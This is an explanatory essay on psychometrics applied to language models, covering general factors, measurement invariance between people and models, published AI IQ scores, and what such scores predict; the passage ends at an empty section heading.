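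Whether a model has one general ability or thousands may matter little for predicting its score on a new task, unless that task draws on different abilities from the tasks already tested. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for ten models: pattern matrices, a search game that tests spatial working memory, and a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. Averaged over all three, the models' scores correlated 0.86 with their scores on standard benchmarks. For matrices presented as pictures, the correlation was only 0.09. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, but a low one is what we would expect if reading a picture requires abilities that the mostly text-based benchmarks do not use.

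### A general factor is not necessarily g

Ilić cites studies that found a general factor in other animals. It explained about 35 percent of the variance in mice, 47 percent across 62 species of primates and more than 44 percent in bowerbirds, while fish may have none. The factor in mice does not mean that a mouse has an IQ, because it describes how mice differ from one another on tasks for mice, such as finding their way through mazes, while g describes how people differ on tasks for people. Both are general factors because they have the same statistical form. Similarly, the studies of language models support the claim that AI systems have a general factor but do not show that they have g.

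Similar loadings on the same tests would be some evidence that the human and AI general factors are the same. Researchers would give one battery to several hundred people and several hundred models, analyse the groups separately and compare the loadings. Psychologists usually compare loadings with the congruence coefficient. To calculate it, they multiply each test's two loadings, add up the products and divide by the square root of the product of the two groups' sums of squared loadings. They often treat a value above 0.95 as a sign that the factors are the same.

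This standard would be too easy for AI systems to meet. Suppose that vocabulary, reasoning and memory have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in people and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in machines. The coefficient is 1.45 / 1.49, or 0.97, even though vocabulary is the best of the three measures of general ability in people and the worst in machines. Any two sets of high positive loadings will look alike on this measure. Researchers would also have to check whether the tests rank in the same order by loading in both groups, using a battery in which some tests have high loadings in people and others have low ones.

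All five groups of researchers compared their factors with human findings from other tests and other samples, so none of them directly tested whether the factors match. Ilić and Gignac came closest when they tried to fit the human arrangement, with four broad abilities under a general factor, to the scores of their 591 AI models. The fit failed because the calculation gave two of the broad abilities a negative variance, which is impossible. The factor model they settled on had a general factor and only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading.

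This failure is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems. Reading and knowledge are hard to separate in people too, and they correlated at 0.91 in one study of 6,701 schoolchildren. The battery also had no good test of reasoning with new material, since two of its three reasoning tests were really mathematics tests. The results do resemble human ones in one respect. The test with the highest loading, 0.96, combined algebra and statistics, and arithmetic is among the tests with the highest loadings in people. But the batteries are so different that this one match could be a coincidence.

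Haznitrama and colleagues compared which versions of the same test tasks people and models found hard. Agreement between two people was typically 0.79, on a scale where 1 means the same order of difficulty and −1 means the reverse. Agreement with people was 0.72 for GPT-5 and 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro, but near zero or negative for the other eight models. This shows that most of the models struggled with different things than people did, but not that their loadings differed. A group of models could find pictures much harder than people do and still have the same loadings.

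The other kind of evidence would be similar causes, but causes are hard to compare because researchers still disagree about what causes g, and people have no parameter count. But model size explained only about a quarter of the differences in general ability in Ilić and Gignac's sample, and its effect was strongest among small models, up to about 10 billion parameters.

Researchers could train the same model several times, changing only the amount of text or computing power, and see which scores rise, an experiment nobody could do with children. If a single ability lies behind the factor, a change that increases that ability should raise every test score roughly in proportion to the test's loading. If the scores rise in some other pattern, the factor is more likely to summarise several abilities that developers usually improve together. Burnell and colleagues' finding on instruction tuning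 hints at several abilities, but only weakly, because the models with and without instruction tuning also differed in other ways.

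## Does an IQ test measure the same thing in a machine?

Even if AI systems had a general factor that closely resembled g, a machine's IQ score might not be comparable with a person's. Suppose a woman and a chatbot both get an IQ of 120, but she worked the answers out and the chatbot had practised on thousands of similar questions. The chatbot's score then reflects less reasoning ability than hers. Psychologists face this problem whenever they compare groups of people, and they have a standard way of checking for it.

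### From equal scores to equal ability

The check uses the one-factor model with all its terms written out:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the score we expect from a test-taker of average human ability. If we measure scores and ability in standard deviations from the human mean, the intercept is 0 for people. The error covers luck and whatever is specific to the test.

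A test has measurement invariance between two groups if members of equal ability have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they are in. Comparing the groups' scores requires invariance, but invariance is not enough, because the test could measure the wrong thing in both groups.

Take a machine that scores 2 standard deviations above the human mean, an IQ of 130, on a test with a loading of 0.8. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can leave out the error. If the test works in the machine as it does in people, then 2 = 0 + 0.8 × ability, so the machine's ability is 2.5. But suppose that practice on similar questions has raised its intercept by 1.5. Now 2 = 1.5 + 0.8 × ability, and its ability is only about 0.6. On the IQ scale, these abilities correspond to about 138 and 109, although the number of correct answers is the same. (With the error included, psychologists would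 give a lower estimate in both cases, because a very high score usually owes something to luck.)

A test can also underestimate a machine's ability. If misreading the pictures in the questions lowers a machine's intercept to −1.5, an average score of 0 implies an ability of about 1.9.

A single score cannot distinguish these cases, because high ability and a high intercept both raise it. Psychologists therefore compare whole groups on several tests. They first check whether the same factor structure fits both groups, for instance whether vocabulary and reading tests belong to the same factor in each. If it does, they can say the groups have a similar pattern of abilities, but they cannot yet compare any numbers.

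The next check is whether the loadings are equal. If they are, a given score gap within either group reflects the same difference in ability. With a loading of 0.8 in both groups, two machines whose scores differ by 0.8 differ by 1 in ability, as two people would. If the machines' loading were only 0.4, the same score gap would reflect a difference of 2. Comparing a machine with a person also requires equal intercepts, because the machines might all have a higher intercept than people.

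Nobody can observe ability directly, but researchers can still check the intercepts, because a real difference in ability should affect some tests more than others. With equal loadings,

difference in average score = difference in intercepts + loading × difference in average ability

Suppose tests of vocabulary, reasoning and memory have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on general ability. If machines were on average one standard deviation higher than people in general ability, and the intercepts were equal, they would lead by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on the three tests. If they actually lead by 0.8, 0.7 and 1.6, something other than general ability has probably raised their memory scores by 1. But this method could not distinguish greater ability from practice that happened to raise the three scores by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

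### Unequal measurement among people

Average scores on IQ tests rose from one generation to the next in the 20th century, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect, after James Flynn. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) examined whether the tests measured the same thing throughout. They analysed new Dutch data from the Wechsler test for adults (1967 to 1999), an aptitude test (1984 to 1995) and a children's test (1982 to 1993), and reanalysed two sets of published results.

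They found that measurement invariance between generations was "untenable". Some subtests showed uniform bias, which means that people of equal ability scored higher in one generation than in another, by the same amount at every level of ability. This is the raised intercept of the worked example. Greater ability may still explain part of the rise in scores, but not all of it. If this can happen between Dutch adults born a few decades apart, we have little reason to assume that a test works the same way in people and language models.

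A test can measure different things even in the same people when they take it again. Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007), in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, studied 941 candidates who took a high-stakes ability test. The first scores showed no measurement bias. When candidates retook the test, their scores depended less on g and more on memory, and no longer predicted what they were supposed to predict. According to Cremieux, a pseudonymous blogger who discusses the study, the test was a medical college admissions exam, and its scores were supposed to predict students' grades over three years.

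Retesting does not always have this effect. Reeve and Lam, in *The psychometric paradox of practice effects due to retesting*, report measurement invariance and stable estimates of ability even though observed scores changed. Arendasy and Sommer (2017), in *Reducing the effect size of the retest effect*, found that the gains were consistent with people learning while taking the test. The gains were considerably smaller when the first session used an adaptive test, in which a computer chooses questions to suit the test-taker.

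The candidates in these studies had at most taken the test before, whereas a language model may have trained on the questions and their answers. Cremieux compares this to showing one group of people the answer key beforehand. Their scores would measure memory, and there would be no reason to expect those scores to predict what other people's scores predict. Machines are easier to test than people in one respect, because each session can start without any memory of the last, as Sühr and colleagues note. But a machine's practice happens during training, and outsiders usually can't find out how much it had.

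### An attempt to run the check on a language model

Cremieux tried to directly test measurement invariance between people and a language model, but reported the result in a blog post written with a one-hour time limit and not peer reviewed.

The test consisted of 26 matrix questions, in which the test-taker works out the rules behind a grid of shapes and chooses the missing shape. Cremieux typed the questions out in words and gave them 50 times to Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024. The human answers came from an earlier study by Krautter and colleagues. Cremieux put the questions into eight groups of three or four and analysed the total score for each group. In people, a single factor fitted the eight totals very well (0.998 on an index where 1 is perfect), with loadings from 0.77 to 0.90.

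Cremieux could not fit this model to Claude's answers because they hardly varied from run to run, so there were no loadings to compare with the human ones. Cremieux acknowledges that this leaves open whether the test is invariant.

Cremieux then compared which questions people and Claude found hard. The four human groups had different amounts of training in the rules, but they tended to get the same questions right. Claude's successes were almost unrelated to theirs. This may have been because Claude read descriptions while people saw pictures, so Cremieux gave the descriptions to 36 people on Discord. Their results resembled those of the other human groups and correlated −0.08 with Claude's.

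The Discord check makes the finding more convincing, but still weak. With only 26 questions, a correlation of −0.08 is compatible with a true value from about −0.45 to 0.3, so it doesn't rule out some agreement. Claude 3 Opus is also an old model, and newer ones may find different questions hard.

Treating 50 runs of one system as a sample of 50 test-takers has a more basic problem. If one woman took a test 50 times and forgot it after each attempt, her scores would vary because of guesses and lapses of attention, not because her ability changed. Even if Claude's answers had varied more, the variation would have been of this kind. Loadings calculated from it would describe one system's inconsistency, whereas human loadings describe how people differ.

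Sühr and colleagues used the same approach with a personality questionnaire, which they gave 100 times to GPT-4. In 470 people, the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounts for 36 percent of the variance in the answers. In GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, or about 6 percent of the variance. They had to exclude 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. The results show what a failed comparison of loadings looks like, but a personality questionnaire can't settle anything about IQ tests. Sühr and colleagues also concede that it is disputable to treat one model as a population.

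*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a related result from three language models given a personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, and their answers did not follow the five-factor pattern found in people, yet the questionnaire's internal consistency sometimes appeared acceptable. The high reliability of AI benchmarks, such as the median of 0.97 in Ilić and Gignac's study, therefore doesn't show that the benchmarks measure what they are supposed to.

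Researchers can get more variation from one system by asking it to play different people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares four models that answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as particular people, using those people's demographic details. For every pair of models, between 16 and 22 of the items had significantly different loadings. If AI models differ this much, an IQ test might be invariant between people and one model but not between people and another.

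Role-playing works less well for tests of ability, apparently because a model that reasons well has difficulty answering like someone who doesn't. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which models answered science questions while playing students of different levels. GPT-4 scored 0.74 on a measure of whether accuracy rose with the assigned level, while the older, less capable GPT-3.5 scored 0.86.

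### Which questions people and machines find hard

Researchers can compare the difficulty of questions for people and machines using only how often each group answers each one correctly. Many modern tests are scored with statistical models, the simplest of which uses the same curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but for single questions instead of benchmarks and with a slope of 1 throughout. In this model, if one question is harder than another for one test-taker, it is harder for everybody. So if the difficulties are the same for people and machines, ranking the questions by the share of correct answers should give the same order for both groups. A different order is evidence against invariance, but the same order does not establish it, because every question might be easier for machines by the same amount for reasons unrelated to ability.

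*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany with 22 models that can process pictures. The models ranged from small, freely available ones to GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash. They all attempted six kinds of task, including mathematics, vocabulary, matrix questions shown as pictures, and mental rotation, which means recognising a shape after it has been turned. Each model answered every question at least ten times, with the answer options in a different order each time.

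Within each task, the correlations between question difficulty for children and for models were mostly positive but small, and slightly larger for bigger models. Children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones. The models did better on the solid ones, but they all scored so close to chance that the difference may mean little. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.3 got every mathematics question right, so they showed no differences in difficulty to compare with the children's.

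Tan and colleagues found that some of the mistakes were more humanlike. In mathematics, sentence comprehension and reasoning about other people's beliefs, the smallest models' pattern of answers was closest to that of less able children, and the larger models' pattern to that of more able children. This did not hold for vocabulary or matrix questions, where the match depended more on the particular model.

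Other studies also give mixed results. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that, on most datasets, question difficulty for language models had little or no positive correlation with difficulty by human standards. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, the correlation was mostly absent or negative. But some of these human standards, such as the number of reasoning steps in a mathematics problem, describe the question rather than how well people answered it.

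By contrast, *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* concludes from earlier work that language models can preserve much of the order in which people find questions difficult, though this varies widely between subjects and tests. This fits the results of Haznitrama and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed well with people but eight other models did not.

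So neither Cremieux's near-zero correlation nor close agreement is typical of all models and tests. Comparing a model with people on an IQ test requires checking whether the order of difficulty is the same for both on that test. Even if it is, the overall level of difficulty may differ. In a study of 1,031 questions from a national achievement test in Brazil, ten language models systematically underestimated how difficult the questions were. Test-takers might find all the questions easier because they are more able or because they have had more practice.

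### Why a machine's score may be too high or too low

**Test questions in the training data.** Suppose a model could solve 30 of the 48 questions on a test without having seen any of them, and the human average is also 30. If it has memorised the answers to 16 questions and solves the other 32 at its usual rate, it gets 20 of those right, for a total of 36. If human scores have a standard deviation of 6, memorisation raises the model's IQ score from 100 to 115.

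Memorised answers can also change the loadings. If every model has memorised the answer to a question, that question no longer separates more able models from less able ones. If only some have, it partly measures what was in their training data. Training data that contains one published test probably contains others, so leaked answers could make scores on different tests correlate.

Kearns cites several studies, the latest by Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in which seemingly meaningless changes to a question, such as rewording it or using different names in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted models' scores. Someone who can share twelve apples between Anna and Ben can also share them between Carla and Dev, so a model whose score falls after such a change may have relied on familiar wording. The drop doesn't prove that the model had memorised the question, since the model might just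 be easy to confuse. The studies also used AI benchmarks, and the size of the effect could be quite different on an IQ test.

Training can make a model's score misleading even if it doesn't include the test itself. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law but only 303 on chemistry. A model that gets 90 percent of the law questions and 50 percent of the chemistry questions right averages 84 percent over the two subjects, but with those percentages reversed it averages 56 percent. Extra training on law can therefore raise a model's total a lot, and Sühr and colleagues think it would be absurd to call this an increase in general intelligence.

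Many IQ questions consist of pictures, which testers often describe in words for a language model. Writing the description involves some of the work that the question was meant to test. A person looking at a matrix has to notice that the shapes differ in number, colour and direction, whereas a model that reads "two black arrows pointing left" has been given these features and only has to find the rule.

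Showing the model the original pictures avoids this but may cause the opposite error, because a model that reasons well may score poorly if it sees badly. In the study by Tan and colleagues, even the best models struggled with picture matrices, although models generally did well in vocabulary and mathematics. The models weren't also given the same matrices in words, so we can't tell how much of this was due to poor vision. A description may be acceptable for testing reasoning alone, but the human norms come from people who had to see the pictures as well as reason about them.

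The instructions also affect a model's score. Tan and colleagues found that asking models with fewer than 4 billion parameters to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy substantially and produced more answers that the scoring software could not read. More detailed instructions that helped large models often hurt small ones, so there may be no set of instructions equally fair to all. Language can affect scores too. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites a 2025 study in which models' scores on the same questionnaire item differed by 5 to 20 percent between translations.

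A chatbot doesn't have human limits on time or memory when it takes an IQ test. In a digit memory test, a psychologist reads out a series of numbers once and the test-taker has to repeat it. When a tester types the same numbers into a chatbot, they remain in the model's input while it writes its answer. The model only has to copy them, so a perfect score is no evidence that it can hold information in mind as a person does.

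Time limits raise a similar problem. People who had a whole day for a 20-minute test would probably score above the published norms. A language model can reason at length in writing before it answers, and a time limit is a poor way to restrict this because the model's speed depends on the hardware. Tan and colleagues instead limited the length of the answers, to 1,024 tokens for the freely available models and 2,048 for the commercial ones. But they did not vary these limits, so we can't tell from their study how much longer answers would have helped.

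**Tools.** Some AI systems can run programs while they answer, so they could write a short program that tries out possible rules for a number series, much as the 960-line student project did. A calculator would help people with the arithmetic subtest, but the people in the norming sample did not have one. If an employer wants to know what the system can do at work, it makes sense to allow the tools it would have there, but its score then can't be ranked against the scores of people who worked without them.

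### A common structure is not a common scale

Psychologists have had the same difficulty with apes. According to Cremieux, Kaufman, Reynolds and Kaufman analysed results from the Primate Cognition Test Battery in 2019 and could make the CHC model of human abilities roughly fit them. This is some evidence that the abilities of apes and people have a similar structure.

It does not tell us how intelligent an ape is on a human scale. Human adults would get nearly everything on the battery right, so their scores would not vary enough for a comparison. Cremieux suggests instead testing preschool children, whose abilities still overlap with those of apes. Even then, the comparison would mainly be about how the tests relate to one another. Apes and children differ in how well they concentrate, follow a procedure and understand the rules, and any of these differences could change the scores or the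 relations between tests. If apes did worse than children at finding hidden food, for example, they might be worse at reasoning or might not have understood what the experimenter wanted. The relations between tests might also change with age, so a match with preschoolers would not guarantee a match with adults.

If researchers found that AI systems' abilities also fit the CHC model, they would have completed the first step of the invariance check. They would still have to compare the loadings and intercepts before they could say that a system with an IQ of 120 is as able as a person with the same score.

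### What a proper test would need

The full check requires many models that really differ from one another. *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, shows how a poor sample can distort the results. Its estimates of question difficulty correlated poorly with both models' error rates and human ratings of difficulty when they were based on the answers of 11 models from the Qwen family. Estimates based on 35 models agreed with the human ratings about as well as the models' error rates did. Because the 11 models were both few and closely related, the study can't show which problem did more harm. Nobody has yet settled which population of models a good sample should represent.

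Researchers would have to write new questions and keep them off the internet until testing was finished. The questions would also need to range from very easy to very hard, because a model that gets everything right gives no information about loadings or difficulty. Several hundred people and as many models as possible would then answer the same questions in the same form, with the same rules about time, notes and tools.

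Some subtests would probably fail the check. Researchers could leave these out and compare people and models on the rest, as long as the remaining subtests covered more than a narrow part of human ability. For example, they might have to drop a digit memory test but might be able to keep a reasoning test with new questions.

Practice would be harder to deal with, since new questions can still be of a familiar type. Sühr and colleagues mention giving every model extra training on the type of task in the test, so that none has an advantage from having seen more of it. This would make the models more comparable with each other. To make them comparable with people, researchers would also have to decide how much practice the people should get, and a person's afternoon with a book of puzzles is hard to equate with a model's training on a million of them.

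## What AI systems score on IQ tests, and what the scores predict

Since 2023, testers have published IQ scores for AI systems ranging from about 60 to 155. The scores vary partly because the models differ and partly because testers use different tests, question formats and marking methods.

### ChatGPT and the Wechsler scale

In early 2023 Eka Roivainen, a psychologist at Oulu University Hospital in Finland, gave ChatGPT part of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most commonly used IQ test. He described the experiment in the Scientific American article *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*. The edition he used has six verbal and five nonverbal subtests. He typed in the questions from five verbal subtests: vocabulary, similarities between things, comprehension, general information and arithmetic. He left out the sixth, in which people repeat digits, because he thought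 ChatGPT had nothing like human short-term memory, and the nonverbal subtests because it had no eyes or hands.

ChatGPT got a verbal IQ of 155. The exact figure is an extrapolation, because on a bell curve only about one person in 8,000 scores that high, and the norming sample had 2,450 people. Roivainen noted that verbal IQ correlates highly with full-scale IQ in the norming sample, and concluded that ChatGPT "appears to be very intelligent by any human standards". This assumes that the correlation found in people also holds for ChatGPT. But he also found a reason to doubt this conclusion, because ChatGPT failed an easy question. When he asked for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children, it didn't answer "Sebastian" but replied that it didn't know which Sebastian he meant.

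A year later, Google researchers tested some of what Roivainen had to leave out. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), they gave several language models the next edition of the Wechsler scale. They turned the verbal and working memory subtests into written prompts for all the models, and gave the perceptual subtests, which use pictures, only to models that could process images. They skipped processing speed because they saw no way to follow the procedure that the human norms require.

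The models scored at or above the 98th percentile of the human population in verbal comprehension (an IQ of about 131). In perceptual reasoning, the models that could take the subtests scored between the 0.1st and 10th percentiles (about 54 to 81). The gap was therefore at least about 50 points. If the two abilities correlate at 0.6 in people, about one person in 10,000 has a gap that large in the same direction. Estimating full-scale IQ from verbal IQ, as Roivainen did, would have been badly wrong for these models.

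Working memory scores were higher still, at or above the 99.5th percentile for most models. But the digits stay in a model's input while it answers, so this is the least informative of the three results. Roivainen had judged that a chatbot couldn't take the digit subtest.

### Eighteen models and a puzzle book

Sherif Abdelkarim, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and four colleagues tested 18 models on a self-scoring set of IQ tests first published in 1996. The set has 14 sections of verbal, numerical and visual questions, according to *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026). The team configured the models to always give their most likely answer, which removes most of the randomness.

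The smallest models, with about seven billion parameters, scored IQs between 89 and 110, and the largest between 111 and 131. The best models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text questions and about 103 on picture questions. GPT-4 answered 79 percent of the verbal questions correctly but only 53 percent of the numerical ones. No model answered any question correctly in the section on counting shapes hidden in a larger pattern. None scored above 20 percent on puzzles with a missing number, although a student's 960-line program had handled number series well in 2003.

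The study appeared in 2026 but tested GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which date from 2023, so its visual results don't show how well current models perform. Bing Chat's "creative", "precise" and "balanced" modes used the same model with different hidden instructions, but the creative mode reached an IQ of 132 and the balanced mode scored lowest. The team also had one model criticise another's answers before the second model tried again. A small model improved when a large one criticised it, but a large model with a small critic got worse because it abandoned correct answers. These IQ scores therefore measure a model together with its instructions and any helpers.

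### TrackingAI's public and unpublished tests

Many recent headlines about AI and IQ are based on results from TrackingAI, a website run by Maxim Lott that tests new models on two sets of questions. One is the free online test from Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs. Lott keeps the other set off the internet so that models can't train on it.

The public test has 35 visual puzzles. According to Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), TrackingAI describes the puzzles in words for text models and shows the original images to models that can process them. If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI may ask the same question up to ten times and count the latest answer. Mensa International calls the test a practice test, and Mensa Norway directs people who want to know whether they qualify for membership to a controlled one. Converting a score on the public test to an IQ is therefore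 less certain than on the Wechsler scale, even for people.

Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* lists TrackingAI's results on the public test for April 2026. Eight models took it in both forms:

| Model | Questions in words | Questions in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT 5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
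| Claude 4.6 Opus | 130 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 106 | 94 |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

Claude 4.6 Opus scores an IQ of 130 or 82, depending on the form of the questions. GPT 5.4 Pro tied for first when the questions were in pictures but came last when they were in words. Across all eight models, the correlation between picture and word scores is −0.01, but it rises to 0.73 when GPT 5.4 Pro is excluded.

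The 73 is more likely to come from a fault in the test run than from an inability to reason in words. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) lists a Pro model with 73 on TrackingAI's public test and 130 on its unpublished one. (It calls the model GPT 5.5 Pro, while the April list attributes the 73 to GPT 5.4 Pro.) A clinical psychologist who got two such different scores from one person would test that person again before writing a report.

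Small differences between high scores also mean little. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it answered 25 of the 35 public questions correctly. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* equates this with beating nine in ten people, or an IQ of about 120. Other models have since scored 145 or more, so the last ten questions together are worth at least 25 IQ points. A model that scores 140 may have answered only two more questions correctly than one that scores 135.

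AI systems usually score lower on the unpublished test. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that o3 scored 136 on the public test at its release in 2025 and 116 on the unpublished one. A score of 136 is higher than about 99 percent of people's, and 116 is higher than about 86 percent. Practice on the public questions is an obvious explanation for the gap, though the unpublished questions may simply be harder.

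By July 2026 the best score on the unpublished test had matched o3's score on the public one. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) gives 136 for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol and Terra, 130 for Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable, and about 117 to 123 for Claude 4.8 Opus and another version of GPT-5.6. Versions of GPT-5.6 that saw the questions as pictures also got 136, which is good evidence that the weakness with pictures in the earlier studies was not permanent. The identical scores may also mean that these models answered nearly every question correctly, in which case the test is now too easy to show differences between them.

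### IQ equivalents

Some published IQ figures don't come from an IQ test. The website AI IQ converts the performance of leading models into estimated IQs. In May 2026 it put GPT-5.5 at about 136 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 131, according to VentureBeat. The text version of Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 141 on TrackingAI's public test a month earlier.

The forum post *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* estimates an AI system's IQ from how rare a person with the same achievement would be. About 7,000 Americans a year do well enough in a mathematics contest to qualify for the next round, the AIME. About 4.1 million Americans are born each year, so roughly one in 600 qualifies, which is also the share of people with an IQ above 144. Six people a year make the American team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, or one in 680,000, which corresponds to an IQ of 170. On this scale,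 o1 reached 144 and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a program for mathematical proofs, reached 170, both in 2024.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result measures how rare an achievement is, not IQ. Most teenagers never train for the Olympiad, and those who make the team don't necessarily have the six highest IQs in their year. By the same method, the world's fastest Rubik's cube solver would have an IQ of about 195, and so would a machine that could match that one skill.

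### Two ways of marking the same answers

A language model often answers in a paragraph where the answer key has one word. Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, therefore marked the same answers in two ways. The exact-match rule accepted only answers identical to the key, while the second rule accepted any answer that another language model judged to contain the right idea. The questions covered four abilities from the CHC model: reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing.

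In mathematics, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 98 percent when the judge marked its answers and 30 percent by exact match. On a 50-question test, those scores would mean 49 and 15 correct answers. If people averaged 30 correct answers with a standard deviation of 10, the corresponding IQs would be 128.5 and 77.5. Roivainen marked ChatGPT's answers himself and gave full points for definitions much longer than those in the manual, nearly all of which would have failed under an exact-match rule.

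So the marking rule can decide the result. That finding is useful, but the paper's IQ scores are much harder to trust. Gemini 2.5 Flash gets 121.4 by the usual formula and 80.7 by a second method based on question difficulty. The usual formula needs a human mean and standard deviation, and Reddy states neither. The judge rated Claude 3 Opus above Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four abilities, yet Claude's IQ is given as 85.0. Four of the eight models in the results have an IQ of exactly 85, 100 or 115, which would be very unlikely if the scores came from counting correct answers.

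In Reddy's results, every model scored 100 percent on the knowledge questions by exact match but only 25 to 62 percent with the judge. These scores are contradictory, because an answer identical to the expected one must contain the right idea. They are also the reverse of Reddy's own example, in which a model answers a question about the capital of France with a full sentence about Paris and gets 0 by exact match and 1 from the judge. A scoring error is a simpler explanation for the results, which Reddy takes as proof that human tests are incompatible with language models.

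Reddy argues that perfect scores for all eight models are practically impossible, with a probability of

(1/2⁵⁰)⁸ ≈ 10⁻¹²⁰

This calculation treats each of the 400 answers as a coin toss, but a model that knows the capital of France doesn't guess it. If each answer had a 99.9 percent chance of being correct, all 400 would be correct about 67 percent of the time. The calculation rules out guessing, which nobody had proposed as an explanation, but it doesn't show whether the test is valid.

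The paper also presents a theorem that the AI general factor depends on correlations in the training data, constraints of the network's design, sensitivity to the wording of prompts, and how the software splits text into tokens. According to the theorem, none of this has anything in common with human g. Reddy doesn't specify how the four combine and gives no proof, so the theorem is an assertion. It isn't obviously true, because people wrote the training data, and the models could have picked up some of the structure of human abilities from it.

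### What IQ predicts in people

Psychologists care about IQ scores because the scores predict performance outside the test, especially at school. *Intelligence and School Grades* (Roth, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 240 samples with more than 100,000 pupils and estimated a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and grades, after correcting for measurement error and for samples with a narrow range of ability. *Intelligence and Educational Achievement* (Deary, Strand and colleagues, 2007) followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between general ability at 11 and a general factor in exam results at 16. Exams measure achievement more reliably than a single teacher's grades, which probably explains part of the difference.

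Estimates of the correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance have fallen since 1998. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, put it at 0.51, a figure textbooks repeated for two decades. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected for the narrow range of ability among people already in a job, and lowered the estimate to 0.31. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2024), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, used only studies from this century and estimated 0.22.

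A person with an IQ of 130 is 2 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.54 between IQ and grades, we expect their grades to be 2 × 0.54 = 1.08 standard deviations above average, better than those of about 86 percent of pupils. With a correlation of 0.22 between IQ and job performance, we expect their performance to be 0.44 standard deviations above average, better than that of about 67 percent of people in such jobs. Individuals vary widely around both figures. A headline that ranks a machine above 98 percent of people therefore suggests a far more confident forecast about work than psychologists would make for a person with the same score.

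Schmidt and Hunter thought that intelligence predicts job performance mainly because more intelligent people learn the job faster. If that is right, the prediction depends on workers remembering next month what they learned today, an ability that hardly any IQ question tests directly. Nearly everyone has this ability, so employers can take it for granted.

In rare cases, people lack the ability to form new lasting memories. Henry Molaison, an American, lost almost all of this ability after brain surgery in 1953. He had an IQ of 112 two years later but needed care for the rest of his life, so his score would have been a very poor predictor of his career.

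### What a score predicts in a machine

GPT-5 resembled Molaison in this respect. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose checklist for artificial general intelligence awards up to 10 points for each of ten abilities, published these profiles for two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
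| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A written IQ test draws mostly on the first four abilities, in which GPT-5 got 36 of 40 points. It got 21 of 60 in the other six, so a written test would have overstated its overall ability. This may not matter for a task completed in a single conversation, such as explaining a contract clause. But an employer who relied on the score might wrongly expect GPT-5 to learn the firm's habits over its first few months, as a new colleague with a high IQ would.

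To test predictive validity properly, researchers would give an IQ test to many models of the same generation, set them all the same jobs, and correlate their test scores with their job performance. No published score has had this kind of follow-up. Haznitrama and colleagues came closest when they found that models' scores on psychological tests closely matched their scores on standard benchmarks, but those benchmarks are also tests rather than jobs.

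### Puzzles with and without instructions

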